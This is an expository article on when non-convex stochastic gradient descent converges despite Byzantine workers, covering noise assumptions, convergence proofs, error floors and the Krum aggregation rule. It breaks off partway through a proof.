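# Bounded variance and independence: when non-convex SGD converges despite Byzantine gradients

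## Distributed SGD and Byzantine workers

Training a machine-learning model means choosing its parameters, a vector x with d coordinates, to make a loss function f(x) small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on its training data. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly moves x a short distance in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a stochastic gradient, an estimate computed from a small random sample of the data.

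Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so engineers spread the sampling over many machines. Some of those machines may return wrong vectors, by accident or by design. Byzantine-robust optimisation studies which training guarantees still hold, and under which assumptions. The problem is hardest, and most relevant to neural networks, when the loss is non-convex, meaning its surface may have many valleys, ridges and flat places.

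### One round of training

The usual arrangement, described by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, has one server and n workers, and runs in synchronous rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Worker i draws a sample of data, computes a stochastic gradient at xₜ and returns a vector vᵢ. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n vectors into one, and takes a step of size γ:

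xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ F(v₁, …, vₙ)

In ordinary distributed SGD, the aggregation rule F is the mean of the workers' gradients. If a worker sends nothing, the server uses the zero vector in its place, so silent workers need no separate treatment. Blanchard and colleagues assume the server is reliable, since classical replication techniques can protect a single machine.

The workers may be processors in one company's data centre or strangers' devices. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) is motivated by federated learning, in which phones keep their owners' data and send only what they compute from it.

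### What a non-convex guarantee promises

Convergence proofs need two conditions on f. The first is L-smoothness: the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) point out in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* that without such a condition, the gradient would be a poor guide to how far to move. The second condition, that f has a lower bound f*, rules out functions such as f(x) = −x, on which an algorithm could descend forever without the gradient shrinking.

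Smoothness implies that f never rises above a certain parabola:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Suppose for the moment that the server has the exact gradient and uses the step size 1/L. Putting y = x − ∇f(x)/L into the inequality gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2L).

Each step therefore lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Over T steps the total fall cannot exceed f(x₀) − f*, because the loss cannot go below f*. Adding up the steps and dividing by T yields

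(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T.

Most proofs for training with noisy gradients or attackers keep this structure and add terms to the right-hand side. The noise adds one term, even without attackers, and the attackers add another.

The bound concerns stationary points, where the gradient is zero. It applies to the average over the run, not to the last iterate, because the gradient can grow again when the path leaves a flat region. If an algorithm returns one of its T iterates at random, the bound holds for that iterate in expectation. Bottou and colleagues interpret the result to mean that SGD spends an increasing share of its time where the gradient is small as training goes on.

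Proofs aim for a point with a small gradient because getting close to the global minimum can take far too many evaluations. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, recall a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin. For functions whose first p derivatives are Lipschitz (they change at a limited rate, as the gradient does above), coming within ε of the global minimum takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/p) evaluations in the worst case. The exponent grows with the dimension d, which is in the billions for modern models. By contrast, gradient descent finds a point with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε in at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps, whatever the dimension. Carmon and colleagues proved that no algorithm, even a randomised one with access to all higher derivatives, can improve on this by more than a constant factor over the whole class of L-smooth functions.

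A stationary point may still be a saddle or a poor local minimum. Carmon and colleagues concede that near-stationarity guarantees no kind of optimality for an arbitrary smooth function. They defend it as a goal because in some problems, such as phase retrieval and low-rank matrix completion, all stationary points of a suitable kind are provably close to global minima, and because local search works well in practice on neural networks. The lack of a guarantee matters more when attackers are present, because a small gradient at the end of training does not rule out that they steered the model towards a worse stationary point than it would otherwise have found.

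Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, require the expected *squared* gradient norm to be at most ε. Their ε therefore corresponds to the square of the ε in Carmon and colleagues' bounds, which can mislead readers comparing the results.

### The Byzantine worker

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must agree on a plan although some of the others are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". Lamport recalls that he first made the army Albanian, because Albania was a closed society and nobody there was likely to object, but a colleague reminded him that Albanians also lived elsewhere, so he changed the name.

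In distributed training, a Byzantine worker can send the server any vector. Of the n workers, b are Byzantine, a fraction δ = b/n, and the other h = n − b are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers can collude and that they know the full system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers sent in the same round. Chen and colleagues assume that they also know all the training data, the server's program and the random bits that the server draws.

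The attacker cannot alter an honest worker's message or corrupt the server, and controls at most b workers, a bound the server often has to know. Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick a new set of Byzantine workers in every round, while Karimireddy and colleagues fix the set for the whole run. Fixing the set matters when a defence relies on a worker's past behaviour.

No real fault is quite like this. The best-documented one is silent data corruption, in which a processor computes a wrong result without raising an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this reason, and trained identical models on each one and on a healthy machine paired with it. The gradient errors were mostly small. On the worst machine, the largest error at any step was about 5% of the gradient's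 length. Even so, the parameters drifted from those on the healthy machines, and some of the faulty machines produced sudden jumps in the loss during fine-tuning.

Such machines are hard to detect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective graphics processors from ByteDance's production clusters. When they repeated the computation that had revealed the fault, one processor might fail every time and another about once in a hundred million attempts. Synthetic stress tests, the common industry practice, missed more than 60% of defective devices.

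A faulty chip does not read the other workers' gradients or plan around the aggregation rule, so the Byzantine model is far too pessimistic for hardware faults. Designing for it means slower training or more machines. But a theorem that holds against every possible vector also holds against whatever a broken chip produces, so nobody has to describe the fault in advance. Lamport and colleagues described the same trade-off in 1982, writing that only assumptions about the type of failure could reduce the cost.

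Pessimism about workers is easier to defend when strangers supply the machines. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, using contributors who could join over the internet without approval. Each participant takes 30 local steps and then sends a compressed summary of how its parameters changed, whereas workers in textbook distributed SGD send a gradient at every step. A validator scores a subset of these submissions by testing whether they lower the loss on small batches of data, and selects the contributors for each round. The system also rescales the submissions relative to their median length, so that no participant can dominate through size alone, as one could in a plain average.

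### One attacker controls any fixed average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Let the server compute F = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ with fixed non-zero weights, let worker n be the attacker, and let u be any vector the attacker wants the server to use.

1. The attacker knows v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ and the weights.
2. It sends vₙ = (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁)/λₙ.
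3. Substituting, F = (λ₁v₁ + … + λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) + (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) = u.

For the mean, every weight is 1/n, so the attacker can make the result equal any vector u by sending n·u minus the sum of the other vectors. Suppose there are ten workers and nine send the same gradient g. To reverse the server's step without changing its length, the tenth worker sets u = −g and sends −10g − 9g = −19g. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a longer vector.

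An attacker with full knowledge can control the mean exactly, but the mean is nearly as vulnerable to an attacker who sees nothing, because a long enough vector outweighs all the others. The server could set λₙ to zero if it knew which worker to distrust, but it does not. According to Chen and colleagues, averaging over a random subset of the workers also fails, because the attacker in their model knows the server's random bits as well as the other gradients.

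The proof relies on the weights being fixed, so it does not apply to rules whose weights depend on the vectors received, such as a rule that shrinks long vectors. In the example, a message of −19g is also easy to spot among nine copies of g. The failure of averaging therefore does not by itself show that robust training is difficult.

### If honest gradients were exact

Suppose that all honest workers hold the same data and compute the full gradient. Their h vectors then all equal ∇f(xₜ). If the honest workers form a majority, this is the only vector that arrives more than n/2 times, so the server can identify it by counting. The server then takes the exact gradient step, and the bound 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T holds with no extra term, however many rounds the attack lasts. The server can also immediately detect any worker that sends a different vector, so an attacker can stay hidden only by sending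 the true gradient, which does no harm.

An honest majority is necessary. If half the workers or more are Byzantine, they can all send the gradient of some other function, and the server has no grounds for preferring the honest group. A bare majority is also enough, whereas the original Byzantine generals problem with unsigned messages requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal. The requirement is weaker here because each worker sends a single vector to a trusted server, so a Byzantine worker can't tell different things to different recipients as a traitorous general can.

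Lamport and colleagues pointed out that such voting requires all the non-faulty processors to produce the same output. Honest workers can do this without computing full gradients. If two of them process the *same* random sample with deterministic arithmetic, they return the same vector, bit for bit, and companies use this to find broken hardware. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes repeating any training step with suspicious metrics and comparing checksums across devices. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps and found genuine corruption in 6% of those replays, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. ByteDance's system feeds an identical batch to two halves of the cluster and looks for the first mismatch. Zheng and colleagues first had to remove ordinary sources of variation, such as the order in which processors add numbers, because these change the last digits and hide the fault.

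Occasional replay works because a defective chip's faults do not depend on whether a step is being checked. An attacker who knows the server's program could behave well on the replayed steps. To protect against b such attackers by voting alone, the server needs 2b + 1 copies of every gradient, so that honest copies outnumber false ones whichever workers are attackers; with ten attackers the computation grows 21-fold. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ByzShield*, list a family of defences built on replicated gradients, and assigning the work more cleverly can reduce the computation in exchange for weaker protection. Blanchard and colleagues object that sending the same sample to every worker defeats the purpose of distributing the work. Karimireddy and colleagues add that such schemes suit a data centre, where one party controls the machines, but do not apply to federated learning,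 where the data stay with untrusted workers.

In ordinary distributed SGD, each worker draws its own sample, so honest workers report different gradients. Suppose the true gradient in some coordinate is 1.0 and four honest workers report 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6. No value occurs twice, so the server can't use a majority vote, and a Byzantine worker that reports 0.3 is hard to distinguish from the honest one that reports 0.4. The server has to tolerate at least as much disagreement as honest workers produce, and an attacker who can see their vectors can measure that disagreement. Differences in the workers' data give an attacker the same opportunity, even when each worker computes its gradient exactly. Larger samples reduce the disagreement caused by sampling noise but not the disagreement caused by different data.

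## Unbiased, independent gradients with bounded variance

Without attackers, the server does not need to tell good gradients from bad ones. It averages them all and takes small steps, and most of the sampling errors cancel. Write gᵢ for the stochastic gradient that worker i computes at xₜ, and ξᵢ = gᵢ − ∇f(xₜ) for its noise. Let Eₜ be the expectation over the samples of round t, with xₜ and everything earlier fixed. The standard analysis makes three assumptions about the noise:

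- Unbiasedness: Eₜ[gᵢ] = ∇f(xₜ), so the noise has mean zero whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- Bounded variance: Eₜ‖ξᵢ‖² ≤ σ² at every point. The squared length adds up all d coordinates, so a variance of s² in each coordinate gives σ² = ds².
- Independence between workers: given xₜ, the noises ξ₁, …, ξₙ are independent.

The proof below does not require the gradients to be identically distributed, though many papers assume it. One worker's noise may be normal and another's skewed, provided both have mean zero and variance at most σ². *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) points out that the samples of different rounds need not be independent either. The noise only needs to have mean zero given the past. The common practice of going through a shuffled data set without repeating samples violates even this condition, because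 halfway through, the average gradient of the remaining samples differs from that of the full data set.

### The proof without attackers

Let ḡ be the mean of the n gradients, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γḡ, and let Δ = f(x₀) − f* be the initial gap.

1. *Smoothness* gives f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ⟨∇f(xₜ), ḡ⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖ḡ‖².
2. Take the expectation over the round's samples. By *unbiasedness*, the inner product becomes ‖∇f(xₜ)‖², and Eₜ‖ḡ‖² = ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + Eₜ‖ḡ − ∇f(xₜ)‖².
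3. The last term is the expected squared length of the average noise. Expanding it produces a product ⟨ξᵢ, ξⱼ⟩/n² for every pair of workers. By *independence*, the products with i ≠ j have mean zero, which leaves (1/n²) Σ Eₜ‖ξᵢ‖².
4. By *bounded variance*, that sum is at most σ²/n.
5. Together, Eₜ[f(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ f(xₜ) − γ(1 − Lγ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + Lγ²σ²/(2n). For γ ≤ 1/L, the bracket is at least 1/2.
6. Add up T rounds. Because f is *bounded below*, the total expected fall is at most Δ. Multiplying by 2/(γT) gives

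(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + Lγσ²/n.

Ghadimi and Lan proved this for a single source of gradients, and Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal give a slightly more general version in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*. The first term accounts for starting far from the goal, and the second accounts for noise.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two are equal, and their sum smallest, at γ = √(2Δn/(LTσ²)). If this value is at most 1/L, the bound becomes

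2σ√(2LΔ/(nT)),

which falls in proportion to σ/√(nT). If the value exceeds 1/L, the noise hardly matters. The server then uses γ = 1/L, and the bound is at most 4LΔ/T.

Take L = Δ = σ² = 1, with n = 16 workers and T = 10,000 rounds. The best step size γ is about 0.057, each term is about 0.0035, and the bound is about 0.007, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.08. With the largest allowed step size, γ = 1, the bound is 0.063, almost all of it from noise. With a step size ten times smaller than the best one, the bound is 0.036, almost all of it from slow progress. A single worker using its own best step size would have a bound of 0.028, four times the bound for 16 workers.

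In practice nobody knows Δ and σ exactly, but a moderate error in estimating them loosens the bound only slightly. A step q times too large or too small multiplies the bound by (q + 1/q)/2, so an error of a factor of two raises it by 25%. Ghadimi and Lan also show that the 1/√T rate still holds when the server overestimates L by a factor of up to √T. If the server does not know T in advance, it can use shrinking steps. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* proves that a weighted average of the squared gradients tends to zero if the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not.

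### No algorithm scales better

By the bound above, nT = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴ stochastic gradients are enough to bring the average squared gradient norm down to ε². Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, under the same assumptions, every algorithm, including randomised ones, needs at least c·LΔσ²/ε⁴ stochastic gradients in the worst case, for some universal constant c.

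Their proof starts from the hard function that Carmon and colleagues built for exact gradients. Each exact gradient of this function reveals at most one new coordinate, and the gradient stays large until the algorithm has found all of the roughly LΔ/ε² coordinates. Arjevani and colleagues then add noise only to the coordinate that the algorithm would discover next. The stochastic gradient there equals the true value divided by p with probability p, and zero otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance stays below σ² if p is of order ε²/σ². The algorithm therefore needs about σ²/ε² queries to find each coordinate, and multiplying this by the number of coordinates gives the bound.

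The total number of samples needed is thus the number of exact gradients the problem needs times the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient to within ε. Arjevani and colleagues note that for convex functions the two corresponding numbers add instead of multiplying. In their construction, all the useful information about the next direction is in rare, large values, which a server that discards outliers would throw away.

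The upper and lower bounds match only in scaling. For algorithms that move only along coordinates they have already seen, a class that includes SGD, the constant in the lower bound's proof is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, while the constant in the upper bound is 8. The theorem rules out a method for which the number of gradients needed grows more slowly than SGD's as ε shrinks, but it leaves open the possibility of a method that needs a thousandth as many gradients as SGD.

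Faster scaling requires further assumptions. Suppose that each sample's gradient changes smoothly with x, in mean square, and that the algorithm can evaluate the same sample at two points. Variance-reduction methods can then use the difference between the two evaluations to cancel part of the noise, and they need only on the order of 1/ε³ gradients. Arjevani and colleagues proved that this is also optimal.

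### Independence buys speed, unbiasedness buys convergence

Independence between workers produces the factor 1/n. If every pair of workers has correlation ρ, meaning that Eₜ⟨ξᵢ, ξⱼ⟩ = ρσ², the variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.1, averaging over sixteen workers reduces the variance as much as averaging over 6.4 independent ones, and no number of workers reduces it more than ten independent ones would. Workers that process the same sample, as in the voting schemes, have ρ = 1, so the extra copies do not reduce the noise.

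The effect of correlated noise still disappears as the step shrinks, because even in the worst case the noise term is Lγσ². The factor γ comes from unbiasedness. In step 1 of the proof, the noise enters through the inner product, which has a factor γ, and through the squared length, which has a factor γ². Unbiasedness makes the first contribution zero on average. Progress per round is therefore proportional to γ and the remaining harm to γ², so halving a small step roughly halves the progress but quarters the harm.

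SGD can converge even when its gradients are biased. The version of the theorem in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* requires only that the expected update point downhill, with ⟨∇f(x), E[g]⟩ ≥ μ‖∇f(x)‖² for some μ > 0, and that its length be at most a fixed multiple of the gradient's. A bias that shrinks with the gradient in this way slows training but doesn't stop it, so an attacker wants a bias that remains when the gradient is small.

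### Any vector in place of the mean

Suppose the server moves along an arbitrary vector mₜ, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γmₜ. Nothing is known about how mₜ arose, so the proof cannot take expectations to remove the inner product. Instead, it rewrites it with the identity

−⟨∇f, m⟩ = ½‖m − ∇f‖² − ½‖∇f‖² − ½‖m‖².

Substituting this into the smoothness inequality gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + (γ/2)‖mₜ − ∇f(xₜ)‖² − (γ/2)(1 − Lγ)‖mₜ‖².

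For γ ≤ 1/L the last term is at most zero, so it can go. Adding up the rounds as before,

(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + (1/T) Σ ‖mₜ − ∇f(xₜ)‖².

This inequality holds for every sequence of vectors, random or malicious, on every run, but its error term has no factor γ. For the honest mean, whose expected squared error is at most σ²/n, it gives only the bound 2Δ/(γT) + σ²/n. In the example with sixteen workers, this bound is never below 0.0625, about nine times the bound of 0.007 obtained from unbiasedness.

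The inequality cannot be improved without further information about mₜ. If f(x) = (L/2)‖x‖² and the server always uses m = ∇f(x) − u for a fixed vector u, the model settles where m = 0. There ∇f(x) = u, so the squared gradient norm equals the squared error ‖u‖². A smaller step brings the model to the same point more slowly.

An attacker can produce such a persistent error even when the server never uses the attacker's number. In the earlier example, four honest workers report 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 when the true value is 1.0. If the server takes the median of five reports, an attacker who reports 0.3 makes the median 0.9, and one who reports 1.7 makes it 1.3. Each honest report is unbiased by itself, but the attacker influences which one the server uses, and the selected report is biased. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the attacker always reports the lowest value, the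 server uses the second-lowest honest report, which is on average 0.30σ below the true gradient. On a quadratic loss, training then stalls around a point where the gradient is 0.30σ, whatever the step size.

An attacker who couldn't see the honest reports could also carry out this attack by sending an enormous negative number. Seeing the reports lets the attacker send an inconspicuous 0.3 instead, or pick in each round whichever of the two middle values does more damage. The update then depends on the round's noise in a way the attacker chose, so step 2 of the proof fails.

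### The error floor

To bound the damage for many aggregation rules at once, recent work measures a rule by a single number κ. Let ḡ_H be the average of the h honest vectors. A rule is κ-robust if its output m always satisfies

‖m − ḡ_H‖² ≤ κ · (1/h) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ_H‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers. The expected spread on the right is at most σ² when all honest workers have the same data distribution. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, split the server's error into the honest average's own sampling error, which is still unbiased, and the rule's deviation from that average, which is not. With equal data, their bound on the average squared gradient norm is, up to constants,

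Δ/(γT) + Lγσ²/h + κσ².

The first two terms are those of ordinary SGD with h workers. The third is an error floor that remains however long training runs and however small the steps are.

No rule can make κ smaller than b/(n − 2b), a limit that Ruan and colleagues take from earlier work. With three attackers among sixteen workers, this limit is 0.3, so with σ² = 1 the floor in this bound is at least 0.3, about forty times the bound of 0.007 without attackers. Ruan and colleagues also proved that no analysis that uses only κ can avoid the term κσ². They constructed a κ-robust rule that errs in a consistent direction by as much as the definition allows, so the model ends up minimising a skewed version of the loss. A particular rule could still do better than its κ suggests, but Karimireddy and colleagues showed that for every memoryless rule, one that uses only the current round's vectors,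 some problem has an error floor proportional to δσ². Worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, avoids this limit because the server's input then carries information from earlier rounds.

Larger batches matter more under attack than in ordinary SGD, because they lower the floor κσ² and smaller steps do not. If each worker averages s samples, its variance falls to σ²/s. Ordinary SGD can reach the same bound with the same number of samples by instead running s times as many rounds with a step s times smaller. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* contains the corresponding calculation for strongly convex losses. Under attack, reducing a floor of 0.3 to 0.007 takes about 43 samples per gradient.

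Robust aggregation rules can hurt training even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 honest workers, similar data on each worker and one sample per gradient. Four robust rules without momentum did much worse than a baseline that averaged the gradients. The baseline used momentum, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. However, the same rules came close to the baseline once they used momentum too. That fits the theory, in which the damage comes from noise passing through the rule.

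Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, place robust aggregation within the older theory of optimisation with inexact gradients. In that theory the server's vector satisfies ‖m − ∇f‖² ≤ ζ² + α‖∇f‖², where ζ² is an absolute error and α a relative one. If α < 1, putting this into the inequality above gives

(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ (2Δ/(γT) + ζ²)/(1 − α).

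Only the absolute error creates a floor, which the relative error magnifies. Gaucher and colleagues prove their own results for strongly convex losses and honest workers that send exact gradients, which differ only because the workers' data differ. They find that the server in that setting can reach the best possible error, up to a constant, without tracking which worker sent which vector, though it cannot do so with stochastic gradients.

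### Noise conditions in order of strength

The bounds so far use only the variance, but some defences rely on stronger conditions, and some noise does not have a finite variance. Each condition in this table implies the one below it with the same constant σ.

| Condition | Definition | Noise that satisfies it but not the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost surely bounded | ‖ξ‖ ≤ σ always | |
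| Sub-Gaussian | E exp(‖ξ‖²/σ²) ≤ e | Normal noise |
| Bounded variance | E‖ξ‖² ≤ σ² | X − 1.5, where X has density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1 |
| Bounded p-th moment, 1 < p < 2 | E‖ξ‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ | Density x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, mirrored for x ≤ −1 |

If ‖ξ‖ ≤ σ, the exponent in the second row is at most 1, so the expectation is at most e. The other two implications follow from Jensen's inequality. The density 3x⁻⁴, an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, has variance 0.75 but an infinite third moment. The convergence theorem for Krum, the aggregation rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, also assumes bounds on the third and fourth moments, so its noise condition falls between the second and third rows.

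On a finite data set, the noise at any fixed x takes finitely many values, so all four conditions hold at that x. The practical questions are how large the constant has to be and whether one constant works for every x.

The differences are large for a server that screens vectors by their distance from the rest, because it has to accept even the most extreme honest vector. Among 1,000 honest workers, the largest squared noise never exceeds σ² under almost sure boundedness. For sub-Gaussian noise, its expectation is at most σ²(1 + ln 1000), about 8σ². Under bounded variance alone, the expectation can be about 630σ², as when each worker's noise is zero except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of having length √1000·σ. An attacker can then send a very long vector that is no farther from the rest than an honest one could be.

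Almost sure boundedness therefore appeals to designers of defences, and some defences that filter workers by their history assume it. Karimireddy and colleagues object that it excludes even Gaussian noise. The lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues also doesn't apply to these defences, because its construction uses noise values of order σ²/ε, which are far larger than σ when ε is small. Arjevani and colleagues knew of no algorithm that exploits almost sure boundedness, but left open whether one could.

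Sub-Gaussian noise makes a single run more reliable, whereas the bounds above concern averages over many runs. If we use the average bound directly to guarantee a small squared gradient norm with probability 1 − Λ, the dominant part of the sample count grows by a factor of 1/Λ², which is 10,000 when Λ = 0.01. Ghadimi and Lan reduce this by running SGD several times (eight for Λ = 0.01) and keeping the result whose gradient, estimated on fresh samples, is smallest. The number of fresh samples grows in proportion to 1/Λ under bounded variance, apart from logarithmic factors, but only logarithmically in 1/Λ under the sub-Gaussian condition.

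Without bounded variance, the theorem fails. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2026) describes the simplest case. SGD starts at the minimum of f(x) = x²/2 and takes one step of size γ with noise ξ of infinite variance. The new point and the gradient there are both −γξ, so the expected squared gradient is infinite for every γ > 0. The paper also proves that SGD converges under such noise when the p-th power of the gradient norm replaces the square.

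Letting the variance grow with the gradient is a separate relaxation. It concerns how the noise changes from point to point, not how heavy its tails are at one point. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* allows a variance of up to M + M_V‖∇f(x)‖², for constants M and M_V. For example, take f(x) = x²/2 and let the stochastic gradient be 0 or 2x with equal probability. Its variance is x², so no single σ² bounds it for every x, but the noise is bounded at each x and is zero at the minimum. In step 2 of the proof, the growing part of the variance combines with the squared gradient. Without attackers, the server only has to keep γ below 1/(L(1 + M_V/n)), and the bound becomes 2Δ/(γT) + LγM/n. With attackers, the growing part also adds to the relative error of the aggregation rule, which a smaller step does not reduce.

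## Noise that is small relative to the gradient

A bias that shrinks along with the gradient slows SGD without stopping it. Blanchard and colleagues built the first convergence theory for Byzantine SGD on this fact. They proposed an aggregation rule, Krum, and set out to prove that its expected output points downhill, whatever the attackers send, as long as the honest noise is small enough compared with the gradient. That condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds, because the noise usually doesn't shrink with the gradient.

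### How Krum chooses a vector

Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, outputs one of the n vectors that the server received. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, it finds the n − b − 2 nearest other vectors and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as its update. If several vectors tie, it takes the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

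Suppose seven workers, two of them Byzantine, report a single coordinate whose true value is 1.0. The honest reports are 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, and each score uses 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. If the attackers send 100 and 17.5, their scores are enormous. The report 1.3 has the lowest score, 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34, so the server uses 1.3.

A rule that compared each vector with *all* the others would choose 17.5, because the sum of squared distances to a set of points is smallest at their mean, and 17.5 is the mean of the seven reports. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such a rule tolerates one attacker but not two, since one can drag the mean away while the other sends the mean itself. They also considered searching for the most tightly packed group of n − b vectors, but the number of groups grows too fast, from 53,130 with 25 workers and five attackers to more than 10²⁰ with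 100 workers and twenty attackers. Krum needs only the pairwise distances, and its running time is proportional to n²(d + log n).

Krum can't exclude attackers who imitate an extreme honest worker. If both attackers in the example send 0.4, each report of 0.4 has two neighbours at distance zero and a score of 0.5² = 0.25, so Krum chooses 0.4. If they both send 1.6, it chooses 1.6.

### What resilience requires

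Write g for the true gradient ∇f(xₜ), G for an honest stochastic gradient and F for the rule's output. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α, b)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α from 0° up to but not including 90°, if two conditions hold whatever the b attackers send:

- ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the moment E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of honest moments, such as E‖G‖² · E‖G‖, whose exponents add up to r.

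The inner-product condition is the downhill condition for biased SGD with μ = 1 − sin α. The moment condition keeps the output from being much longer than honest gradients, so small steps can still control the γ² terms.

The α in the inner-product condition comes from a geometric argument. If E[F] lies within a distance r < ‖g‖ of g, the angle between them is at most α, where sin α = r/‖g‖, and the inner-product condition follows. The condition alone does not limit the angle to α. For g = (1, 0), an expected output of (1, 10) meets the condition even with α = 0, yet it points 84° away from the gradient. One step of the convergence proof uses the angle itself, so it needs the distance bound, which the analysis of Krum is meant to supply.

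### Why a winning attacker must be close to honest vectors

When an honest vector wins, its distance from the true gradient is ordinary noise. The difficult case is a Byzantine winner, which could in principle be anything. The proof bounds its position by comparing scores:

1. Let vₖ be the Byzantine winner. Its score is at most the score of any honest vector vᵢ.
2. Besides itself, vᵢ has n − 1 possible neighbours and uses n − b − 2 of them, so it leaves out b + 1. At most b of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest.
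3. Every neighbour of vᵢ, including any Byzantine one, is at least as close to vᵢ as this omitted honest vector. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound the whole score of vᵢ, and with it the score of vₖ.
4. At least n − 2b − 2 of vₖ's own neighbours are honest. Since the score of vₖ is small, vₖ must be close to them.

Two independent honest gradients have an expected squared distance of at most 2σ². The omitted honest vector may be the farthest of all, so the proof replaces its squared distance by the sum over all n − b − 1 other honest vectors. This gives

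E‖vₖ − (average of its honest neighbours)‖² ≤ 2σ² · ((n − b − 2) + b(n − b − 1))/(n − 2b − 2).

Blanchard and colleagues then add up the bounds for every worker that might win, n − b honest ones and b Byzantine ones, and conclude that ‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ η(n, b)σ, where

η(n, b) = √(2(n − b + (b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1))/(n − 2b − 2))).

Their own σ is the standard deviation per coordinate, so their √d·σ corresponds to σ here. According to the theorem, Krum is (α, b)-resilient with sin α = ησ/‖g‖ if n > 2b + 2 and

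η(n, b)σ < ‖g‖.

With 25 workers and five attackers, η is about 11.3, so the gradient has to be more than eleven times as long as the standard deviation of an honest worker's report. The proof adds up the bounds for all possible winners, although only one wins. This makes the result loose, and η grows in proportion to n when the fraction of attackers is fixed and to √n when their number is fixed.

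The proof also has a gap, because it measures the output's distance from the average of the winner's honest neighbours and treats that average as an unbiased estimate of g. Each honest gradient is unbiased, but the attackers influence which honest vectors become the winner's neighbours. Suppose both attackers in the example send 0.4 and one of them wins the tie. The winner's honest neighbours are then 0.4 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.65, and the attackers can push this mean below the true value in every round.

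### A proof with a smaller multiplier

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure the distance from ḡ_H, the average of *all* the honest vectors. The attackers cannot influence this average, so its expected value is g. Their version of Krum scores each vector by its squared distances to its n − b − 1 nearest others, one more than the original uses. Let V be the average squared distance of the honest vectors from ḡ_H. If we count each vector among its own neighbours, every score is an average over n − b squared distances.

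1. Averaged over all pairs of honest vectors, the squared distance is 2V. At least one honest vector therefore has a score of at most 2V, and the winner's score is no higher.
2. The winner's n − b nearest vectors include at least n − 2b honest ones.
3. These honest vectors are close to the winner, because its score is low, and close to ḡ_H, because the honest spread is V. By the triangle inequality, the winner is close to ḡ_H:

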